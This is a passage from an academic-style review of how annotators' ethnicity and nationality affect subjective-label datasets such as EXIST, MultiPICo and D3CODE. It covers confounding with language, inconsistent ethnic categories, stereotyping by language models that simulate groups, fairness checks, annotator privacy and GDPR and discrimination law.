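Two groups can also seem to judge differently because they received different texts. In EXIST, annotators called 49% of Spanish tweets sexist but only 41% of English ones. Suppose that 80% of Hispanic annotators and 30% of White annotators work on Spanish tweets, and that everyone would give the same answer to the same tweet. Hispanic annotators will then call 47.4% of their tweets sexist and White annotators 43.4%, a gap of four points with no difference in judgment. (The shares of annotators are invented, the label rates are real.)

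A model that doesn't recognise the language well could learn this gap as an effect of ethnicity. It would then overestimate how often Hispanic users find English tweets sexist. This mistake would go unnoticed in an ordinary test and even improve the model's score, because the same link between ethnicity and language usually holds in the test data.

This problem also affects small groups within a single language. If the three Middle Eastern annotators in the EXIST training data happened to receive batches with many sexist tweets, their whole group would look strict.

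In a regression on the Measuring Hate Speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators appeared to react differently to texts with many slang words, misspellings or non-Latin characters. When they inspected the data, they saw that such texts happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. They treat the effect as a sampling artefact and warn that language models may learn it.

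In some datasets, the annotators' country and the country of the text are the same by design. *GENDIS* (2026) contains 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, and a small panel from each country labelled that country's comments. Local annotators are more likely to understand the slang and references. But if Kenyan comments get more negative labels, the data can't show whether the comments are more hostile or the Kenyan panel is stricter.

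MultiPICo may have a milder form of this problem. Its English conversations come from five regional varieties of English, and their annotators come from the five corresponding countries. If Irish annotators labelled Irish posts more often than other annotators did, and Irish posts are more ironic, a model can learn that Irish people are more likely to see irony in any post. The dataset lists each text's variety and each annotator's nationality, so developers can count how often the two match before they train a model.

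Familiarity has a different effect. An Irish annotator may recognise a joke about Irish politics that an Australian takes literally. That would be a real difference between readers, but it would probably disappear or reverse on a post about Australian politics, and an additive model cannot represent that change.

### Ethnic categories across countries

Another problem with ethnicity is that its categories differ between datasets. EXIST has eight: Black or African American, Hispano or Latino, White or Caucasian, Asian, Asian Indian, Middle Eastern, Multiracial, and other. MultiPICo has five: White (315 annotators), Other (66), Mixed (64), Asian (44) and Black (13). It has no recorded ethnicity for four more annotators.

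MultiPICo's five categories match the headings in the British government's question template *What is your ethnic group?* EXIST's categories are closer to American ones, although its annotators live in up to 45 countries. A model trained on both datasets would treat "Asian" as one group, even though Indian annotators have their own category in EXIST and probably belong to "Asian" in MultiPICo.

British forms are inconsistent with each other. *Ethnic group*, from the British statistics office (ONS), lists Chinese people as Asian, but a British survey question in a World Bank archive puts them under "Chinese or other ethnic group". *Asking about sex gender and ethnicity in your experiments*, a guide from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, has separate options for Latino people and for people from the Middle East or North Africa.

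*Major Changes to the Internet Spec for 2015 National Test* describes a US Census Bureau test of whether to ask about Hispanic origin and race in one question or two. Researchers may also recode the answers afterwards. *Race and ethnicity*, a guide to the categories of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recodes the answer "Middle Eastern" alone as "Unknown" race. The table shows how the same person can end up in different groups.

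| Annotator's background | British five-way question | Other schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Asian | "Chinese or other" in the World Bank archive's survey |
| Indian | Asian | Asian Indian in EXIST |
| Egyptian | no obvious option | Middle Eastern in EXIST; "Unknown" race after NIH recoding |
| Mexican | no obvious option | Hispano or Latino in EXIST |
| Caribbean and White | Mixed | White after NIH recoding |

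The missing options affect many of MultiPICo's annotators. Fifty are nationals of Arab countries and 98 are nationals of Mexico, Colombia, Brazil or Argentina, together 29% of the pool. Many of them probably chose "Other" or "Mixed". The 39 Indian nationals may make up most of the 44 Asian annotators. If so, ethnicity partly repeats nationality and language, which could be why ethnicity and nationality gave the same soft-label distance of 0.435.

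The same category label can mean different things in different places. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe demographic data as "an attempt to collapse complex social concepts into categorical variables". They point out that being Black in the United States involves generations of oppression and disenfranchisement as well as skin colour. A Black annotator who grew up in Nigeria, where most people are Black, has a different history, but a model with one embedding for "Black" uses it for both this annotator and a Black annotator from the United States.

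MultiPICo's 13 Black annotators are too few to represent either history, even though they supplied roughly 2,400 labels, about 190 each. If the share of posts that a person calls ironic has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across members of a group, the average for 13 people has a standard error of 4.2 points. For the 315 White annotators, the standard error is 0.8 points.

Self-identification is usually the best way to record ethnicity. Andrus and Villeneuve compare it with having someone else assign the category and with predicting it from other data. They think self-identification is likely to give the most accurate labels, although many people will decline to answer. But people cannot record their ethnicity accurately on a form that lacks the right option.

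### The same texts in many countries

To find out whether nationality matters in itself, researchers need people from several countries to label the same texts. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive English comments were. At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments, so differences between regions can't come from some regions getting more offensive comments.

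Annotators from China, Brazil and Egypt still gave significantly different ratings from the others. For each region, the researchers also divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The ratios ranged from 1.00 for the Sinosphere (China and neighbouring countries) to 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, and six of the eight were significantly above 1.

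However, agreement within each region was very low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Knowing where someone lives therefore helps little in predicting how they will rate a particular comment. Davani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues, which similarly found that views of online hate varied by country but varied more by individual.

A regional category can hide differences between the countries in it. China's ratings stood out, but people in the Sinosphere agreed with one another no more than with outsiders.

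Davani and colleagues report that regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups such as Muslims or transgender people. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the regions' majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for randomly selected ones. But if each region's vote had been a coin toss, the average would have been about 0.46. With as few as three ratings per region, one person can easily change a majority vote, so the result is weak evidence of stable regional views.

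Using one language for everyone can also make misreadings look like cultural differences. All participants reported a high level of English, and they could mark a comment as one they didn't understand. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for 6% of comments on average, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that North Americans understood the English comments less well, so they may have been more willing to say when they didn't understand one. If people elsewhere guessed instead, the data include their misreadings.

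Region was also linked to moral values, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. The people who agreed most strongly with all six kinds of moral concern came mainly from the Indian, sub-Saharan African and Arab regions. Nationality may therefore stand in for values, but some of the pattern could come from a general tendency to agree with survey statements.

In their split-half analysis of these data, Maurer and colleagues found that no country had an effect on its own in both halves. Several effects combined country with other characteristics, such as age and economic status for Egyptians, or belief in equality for Chinese annotators. Egyptians reacted differently to abusive words in only one half.

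The dataset omits some differences that matter locally. It does not record caste, for example, because the researchers used only categories that people recognise in most countries. It also has no Eastern European region because Russia's war in Ukraine halted data collection there, as *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) explains.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) presents a smaller dataset of 1,580 English posts, each with labels from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The posts include 600 from the four countries other than the United States, so researchers can check whether, say, Singaporeans judge all posts more strictly or only posts from Singapore. Native language still varies, since English is an official language in Singapore and South Africa but not everyone's main language.

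According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Lee and colleagues trace disagreement between countries to different readings of sarcasm and to personal biases on divisive topics. People in a country may well share a way of reading sarcasm, but personal biases sound more like differences between individuals, which nationality would capture only in part.

### Ethnic differences within one country

Comparing ethnic groups within one country removes many of these problems, and such comparisons still find differences. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests which attributes help explain polarised labels, where annotators split into opposing camps. Ethnicity was linked to polarisation in all but one of the toxicity and hate speech datasets tested. It was the strongest factor in both parts of the DICES chatbot safety dataset and the second strongest in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset.

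The annotators in the smaller part of DICES all live in one country and rated the same conversations, so neither country nor text assignment can explain differences in ratings between ethnic groups. Ethnicity probably carries some information about how people judge these conversations, but it may stand in for income, religion or politics, which the dataset does not record. The effect can also be systematic but too small to help much in predicting an individual's ratings, as Wang and colleagues' analysis of DICES suggests.

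### Tests to separate the explanations

The simplest test for MultiPICo would be to give the model each post's language instead of the annotator's nationality. If the gain is the same, nationality added nothing beyond language. A multilingual encoder would be a useful second check because it can detect the language from the text.

A shuffled control can also help separate the effect of language from that of origin if researchers reassign nationalities only among people who label posts in the same language. An Austrian might become German or Swiss, but never Brazilian, so the false nationality would still reveal the person's language but not where they come from. The table uses the scores from the irony experiment to show the individual-label errors to expect under two simple explanations.

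| Input | If nationality works only through language | If annotators differ by nationality within each language |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Nationality shuffled among all annotators | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Nationality shuffled within each language | 0.307 | 0.318 |
| True nationality | 0.307 | 0.307 |

Real results would probably fall somewhere in between. The shuffle would also leave some people with their true nationality by chance. If the 27 Germans, 25 Austrians and 21 Swiss all labelled German-language posts, about a third of them would keep theirs. Languages whose annotators all have the same nationality cannot contribute to the test, because the shuffle changes nothing for them.

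If a model predicts labels better with annotators' true nationalities than with shuffled ones, the cause could still be which texts each annotator was given. To rule that out, researchers should shuffle nationalities only among annotators who labelled the same texts, or test the model on texts labelled by people from every country. They should also test it on annotators whose labels it was not trained on, because a nationality shared by only one or two annotators can identify a person.

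New datasets could avoid much of this by recording language and residence separately from nationality. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recorded the first language of its 21 annotators, their proficiency in English and the age at which they began to learn it. A nationality field alone would not have shown that one annotator is a native speaker of both German and Italian, or that another grew up with English and Asante Twi, a language of Ghana.

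With such records, researchers could compare people who share one characteristic but not another. For example, Indians in Britain share a country of residence with British people there and a nationality with Indians in India. If all three groups labelled the same English posts and had similar levels of English, comparing their labels would help show whether nationality or residence matters more. This comparison isn't possible with MultiPICo because none of its Indian annotators live in India.

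## Stereotyping, privacy and unequal treatment

A classifier with demographic inputs can base predictions about people on their group, even if they have never labelled anything for it. These predictions amount to stereotypes when they rely on only a few annotators from the group or ignore large differences among its members. Who is harmed depends on where the demographic attribute comes from and how a platform uses the prediction.

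### From three annotators to everyone like them

The EXIST training data has three Middle Eastern annotators. Suppose they called 80%, 70% and 30% of their tweets sexist, an average of 60%, while the average for all annotators was 45%. An additive model that fits these rates would add about 0.61 to the logit for any Middle Eastern person.

A counterfactual test can show the effect by changing only the annotator's ethnicity and keeping the tweet and the rest of the profile fixed. If a tweet has a logit of −0.3 for an annotator whose group has no shift, the predicted probability of "sexist" is 0.43, so the predicted label is no. For an otherwise identical Middle Eastern annotator, the probability is 0.58 and the label becomes yes.

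The model makes this prediction for every Middle Eastern user with that profile, even those who resemble the most lenient of the three annotators. This is the ecological fallacy again. The average also depends heavily on which people happened to take part.

| Annotators behind the shift | Share called sexist | Shift in the logit | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
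| Without the strictest | 50% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Without the most lenient | 75% | 1.30 | 0.73 |

Developers can shrink shifts towards zero when they are estimated from little data. This would make the prediction more stable but would not restore the differences between the three annotators.

Groups sometimes do differ, so a changed prediction may be correct. Checking this requires comparing the change with the difference between real members of the two groups. Occhipinti and colleagues published averages that make this comparison possible for language models that receive a profile in the prompt. The table shows how much the average rating changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, when one attribute is swapped for another.

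| Swap and task | Real annotators | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black, offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| White to Asian, offensiveness | +0.015 | +0.036 | +0.039 |
| White to Black, politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| White to Asian, politeness | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Man to woman, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |

On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models exaggerate the gap between Black and White annotators by about half, and they predict a gap between women and men that is absent from the real ratings. On politeness, they predict a difference in the wrong direction for Black annotators but come close to the real difference for Asian annotators.

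Occhipinti and colleagues count the Asian profile as a failure on politeness because it raised the models' ratings, although Asian annotators gave lower ones. But the White profile raised the ratings even more, so changing the ethnicity from White to Asian cancels the shared rise and lowers the ratings.

In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) ran a similar test on toxicity ratings. They took short descriptions of people that mentioned neither ethnicity nor politics and added only the word "black" or "conservative". They conclude that the effects of such descriptions are controllable and repeatable. This is useful for researchers who want varied labels, but repeatable effects can still reflect stereotypes.

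*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that adding explicit or dialect markers of the speaker's ethnicity to a sentence made language models reverse some of their hate speech labels, though larger and newer models did so less often. The study varied the ethnicity of the speaker, not the annotator, so a developer who puts "Indian" in a prompt to describe an annotator should check that the model does not apply the label to the writer of the text.

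### Misportrayed and flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give general reasons to expect language models to misrepresent groups. Web text rarely states its author's identity, and when a text mentions a blind person, for example, its author may well be sighted. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely answer, which discourages varied answers.

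They tested both ideas in studies with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. For each identity and question, they collected 100 answers from members of the group and 100 from each of four language models told to speak as a member. They also asked outsiders to imitate the group. They then used six measures of similarity to check whether a model's answers were closer to the imitations or to the members' own answers.

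One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Speaking as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

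They found no such misportrayal when people and models judged toxicity, because stating an identity made little difference to the answers. This result is the closest to label prediction, but it comes from only three messages and covers only race.

The flattening was more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five available categories. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made it incoherent before it became as varied in meaning as people's answers.

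These models are from 2023 and long outdated. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, on two large attitude surveys. They measured how much of the variation in answers each demographic attribute explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers.

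The same happened with nationality. In a survey covering 63 countries, three of the models gave answers that were more strongly linked to country than real people's answers were, on nearly every question. A lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics predicted 39% of individual answers correctly, while no model exceeded 28%.

Chen and colleagues describe this as the opposite of flattening, but the two can go together. The share of variation that a group explains is

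η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose two groups of equal size average 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.1, group membership explains 50%, because the model has made the members of each group nearly identical.

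Other studies find that models' answers differ too little between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave very similar answers for groups whose human answers differed a lot. Part of that result may come from selecting pairs of groups with large differences. The pairs that differ most in a sample usually include some that differ by chance, and a model cannot be expected to reproduce those differences.

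The evidence that models' simulated answers vary too little within groups is more consistent. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people's answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a group's average judgment is much easier to predict than the full spread of its members' judgments.

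Asking a model about a specific group can also make it less accurate than asking it about people in general. *SimBench* (2025) reports this for questions chosen because groups disagreed strongly about them, so the drop in accuracy is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

### Groups that lose by giving their attributes

Using people's attributes can improve a trained classifier overall while making it worse for some of those people. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows this with a small example, retold here as predictions about one tweet. The 101 people below are divided by age and gender, and everyone in a group gives the same answer.

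| Group | People | Their answer | Errors, text only | Errors with age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | not sexist | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | sexist | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | sexist | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | not sexist | 0 | 0 |
| All | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

A text-only model predicts "not sexist" for everyone, since 51 of the 101 annotators give that answer. An additive model with separate effects for age and gender can get at most three of the four groups right. Its accuracy is highest when it gets the smallest group wrong: young women, for whom the text-only model was always right. An extra weight for the combination of age and gender would fix this if there were enough annotators to estimate it.

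Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using such attributes. The first, rationality, is that no group should get less accurate predictions than it would from a model without the attributes. The second, envy-freeness, is that no group should get better predictions by claiming to be a different one. Checking both requires training only one extra model, without the attributes.

The evidence here comes from medical predictions rather than label prediction. In a model that screens for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised it by 2.8 percentage points for men under 30 and by 2.6 points for women over 60. There were only 49 men under 30, so the increase for them amounts to between one and two extra errors.

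They report that in four of six medical datasets, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate when they used the most common kind of model. The counts behind this are hard to interpret, because for some datasets the significant gains and losses add up to more than the number of groups. The worked example is therefore evidence that the problem can occur, but the medical results are weaker evidence of how often it does.

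They applied the check in a case study of kidney patients. Using sex and race reduced the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. Men whose race was recorded as "other" would have got better predictions by reporting any different race. The test set contains only about 400 patients in six groups, so these estimates are also rough.

If adding demographic attributes makes a model's predictions worse for a group, the simplest remedy is to use the model without attributes for that group. Developers of a text classifier could make this choice separately for each demographic group if they have enough labels from new annotators to tell a real loss from chance.

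### Who supplies the attribute

A training dataset records its annotators' attributes, but a deployed system has to obtain the attributes of the people whose labels it predicts. One example is a platform that hides posts it predicts someone will find offensive.

Users may supply their own attributes. The filter could then hide posts from a user who says she is Middle Eastern but show them to an otherwise identical White user, as in the example above. It hides too much if she is more tolerant than the annotators from her group, and may protect her too little if she is stricter. She at least knows what she has told the platform and can ask it to stop using the information, unless the platform requires a profile for filtering.

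The platform may instead infer ethnicity from names, language or contacts. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users belong to a group, and the platform's classifier recognises 90% of members but wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. It will assign 45 members and about 48 non-members to the group. Although the classifier seems accurate, more than half of the people who get the group's filter will not belong to the group.

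People cannot correct an inferred attribute that they do not know about. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of Facebook, which was criticized for inferring users' "ethnic affinity". According to *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), guessing the attributes of people who decline to give them can also make predictions less accurate than a generic model's, even when the guesses are right.

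A language model may make such an inference without being asked. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. These models therefore associate names with demographic groups, so a username in a prompt could affect a moderation decision even if the platform records no ethnicity.

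Finally, an operator may choose whose views count, as moderators do in jury learning. The demographic attributes then belong to annotators or simulated people. An author whose post is removed may have supplied none, so requiring the author's consent offers no protection. An operator could also keep a profitable kind of post by choosing a panel that tends to tolerate it, then present the outcome as the community's opinion.

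Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that developers should state such choices openly. They do not think a personal model for each user avoids the problem, because someone must still decide when personalisation is appropriate. For example, a filter that shows users only what people like them accept could reinforce misinformation they already believe.

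### What happens without demographics

A system that leaves out demographics still involves a choice about whose views count. A majority vote favours the groups that supply the most annotators. If a group makes up 10% of a large pool and each text gets five random annotators, 59% of texts will have no annotator from the group. The group will make up a majority of the annotators on fewer than 1% of texts, and the same rate applies to posts that attack the group.

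*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) looked for this effect in a sentiment dataset. Agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). The reported test seems to be based on about 2,390 annotators, but the dataset has 1,481, so the result may be less certain than it appears.

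The case is stronger for posts about specific groups. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity ratings for 6,822 posts that mention one of eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the mentioned group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts.

Some of that disagreement would occur even if the groups did not differ. Agreement among the annotators was modest, so two sets of three people drawn from the same pool would differ on about 23% of posts. But Suvarna and colleagues also found a pattern that chance does not explain well. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and rated posts about Asian people as less toxic.

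A majority of outsiders can therefore harm a group by leaving up posts that the group finds harmful, or by taking down posts that the group does not mind, such as jokes among members or reclaimed slurs. A system that tries to protect minorities only by becoming stricter would make the second problem worse.

Existing toxicity detectors matched the members' verdicts 63.6% of the time on average. Since about 40% of the posts are toxic, always answering "not toxic" would be right roughly 60% of the time. Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the members' verdicts and improved on the best existing system by 5.5 points. Some of the gain probably comes from training on the same kind of posts.

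This approach takes the targeted group's view into account without requiring users to disclose their ethnicity. Developers need demographics to recruit annotators and choose whose labels to use, but the finished model takes only the text as input. The approach still has to combine the opinions of group members, who often disagree.

Even without a profile, language models match some groups of annotators better than others. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the models' ratings were closer on average to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators', by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also matched college graduates best. Part of the racial gap may arise because each text had fewer Black annotators, especially for the base models, where the gap shrank after the researchers adjusted for this.

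No one could have measured these gaps without demographic data, which is a strong reason to collect annotators' attributes but a weaker reason to use them as model inputs.

### The annotators' own privacy

Individual labels record what a particular person thinks, which makes them both useful to researchers and sensitive. An annotator's ratings can show how they react to slurs, religion or claims about women, and some datasets also list the annotator's politics, religion and sexual orientation.

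Removing names does not guarantee annotators' anonymity. Suppose someone knows that a colleague labels data on Prolific and knows her age, ethnicity, education and country. If only one annotator in a published dataset fits that description, her labels are identifiable, along with any other attributes in her row. A consistent annotator ID makes this worse because it links all of her answers.

The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one non-binary annotator. They left these groups out of their comparison because the samples were too small. If a dataset lists the only non-binary annotator's labels separately, knowing that person's gender is enough to identify them.

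A common protection is to publish only profiles shared by a minimum number of people, and to merge or remove the rest. But if all five people who share a profile called a post acceptable, anyone who knows that a person is among them also knows that person's answer. Merging small groups also hides the people whose views researchers most often want to study.

Prabhakaran and colleagues still recommend publishing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and adding demographics where developers can do so responsibly. As a compromise, developers could publish the labels with broad demographic categories and give approved researchers the full profiles. They could also publish results for each sufficiently large group instead of the underlying rows.

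An annotator who consents to rate comments for a study has not necessarily agreed to have their data used in a model that predicts what "Black women" think. Andrus and Villeneuve list using data in ways people did not expect among the main risks of collecting demographic data. A consent form should therefore say whether annotators' demographic attributes will be used only to analyse the labels or also to make predictions about other people.

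Members of small groups carry more of this burden. If a project needs five Middle Eastern annotators for every text and can find only ten, each of them must label half the texts on average. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues warn that collecting minority views can place an undue burden on the minority group, especially if the group does not get a better service in return.

### What the law covers

European data protection law treats ethnicity and nationality differently. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies. The same rule covers other categories, such as political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and, under certain conditions, scientific research.

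Article 9 of the GDPR does not list nationality, age or gender. They are still personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis to process them and must respect the regulation's limits on what the data is used for and how much is collected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new exceptions to Article 9, including one for developing AI, so developers should check the text in force.

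The word "revealing" in Article 9 of the GDPR makes the article's scope less clear than its list of sensitive characteristics suggests. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, the article probably covers an ethnicity that a platform infers from a name, or from nationality combined with first language.

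Replacing annotators' names with codes does not by itself take a dataset outside the GDPR. Under Recital 26, data are still personal if someone could identify the person by means that they are reasonably likely to use. Annotators with unique demographic profiles may well be identifiable in this way.

Discrimination law concerns how people are treated, whatever data a system uses. The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) prohibits discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in areas including employment, education and publicly available services. It does not cover different treatment based on nationality, but Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

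Using different filter thresholds for different ethnic groups could be direct discrimination if it treats one group less favourably. Both laws also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Deleting the ethnicity feature therefore does not guarantee that a system is lawful, because a text-only model that removes far more harmless posts by Black users than by other users could still be indirectly discriminatory.

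### Comparing the safeguards

The main proposals protect different people, and none of them deals with every problem.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Use demographics only for analysis | no user's prediction depends on their group | the majority's view may still prevail |
| Let users opt in | users know about the attribute and can refuse | annotators and authors of posts have no say |
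| Report results for each group | an overall gain cannot hide a group's loss | small groups give unreliable results |
| Restrict access to full profiles | annotators are harder to identify | fewer outsiders can check the findings |
| Recruit members of targeted groups | real people replace a simulated opinion | members disagree, and a few may do much of the work |

Cai and Zafarani favour the first option for their own model, which they describe as a tool for analysis, not a moderation system. If others deploy such models, Cai and Zafarani want informed consent and strong privacy protections.

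Joren and colleagues show what informed consent could involve. Their system tells people how much more accurate their predictions should be if they provide an attribute, and does not ask for attributes that would not improve accuracy. Anyone who declines gets predictions that are, on average for their group, at least as accurate as those of a model trained without personal attributes. They tested the system on medical data, where a later diagnosis can show whether a prediction was right.

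This promise would be harder to make for offensive posts. The platform would need labels from new people in each group to estimate the gain, and the estimate would still be an average. The platform might tell a user that her ethnicity improves predictions by one percentage point when it actually makes the predictions about her worse. If she rated a few posts, the platform could test its predictions against her own answers.
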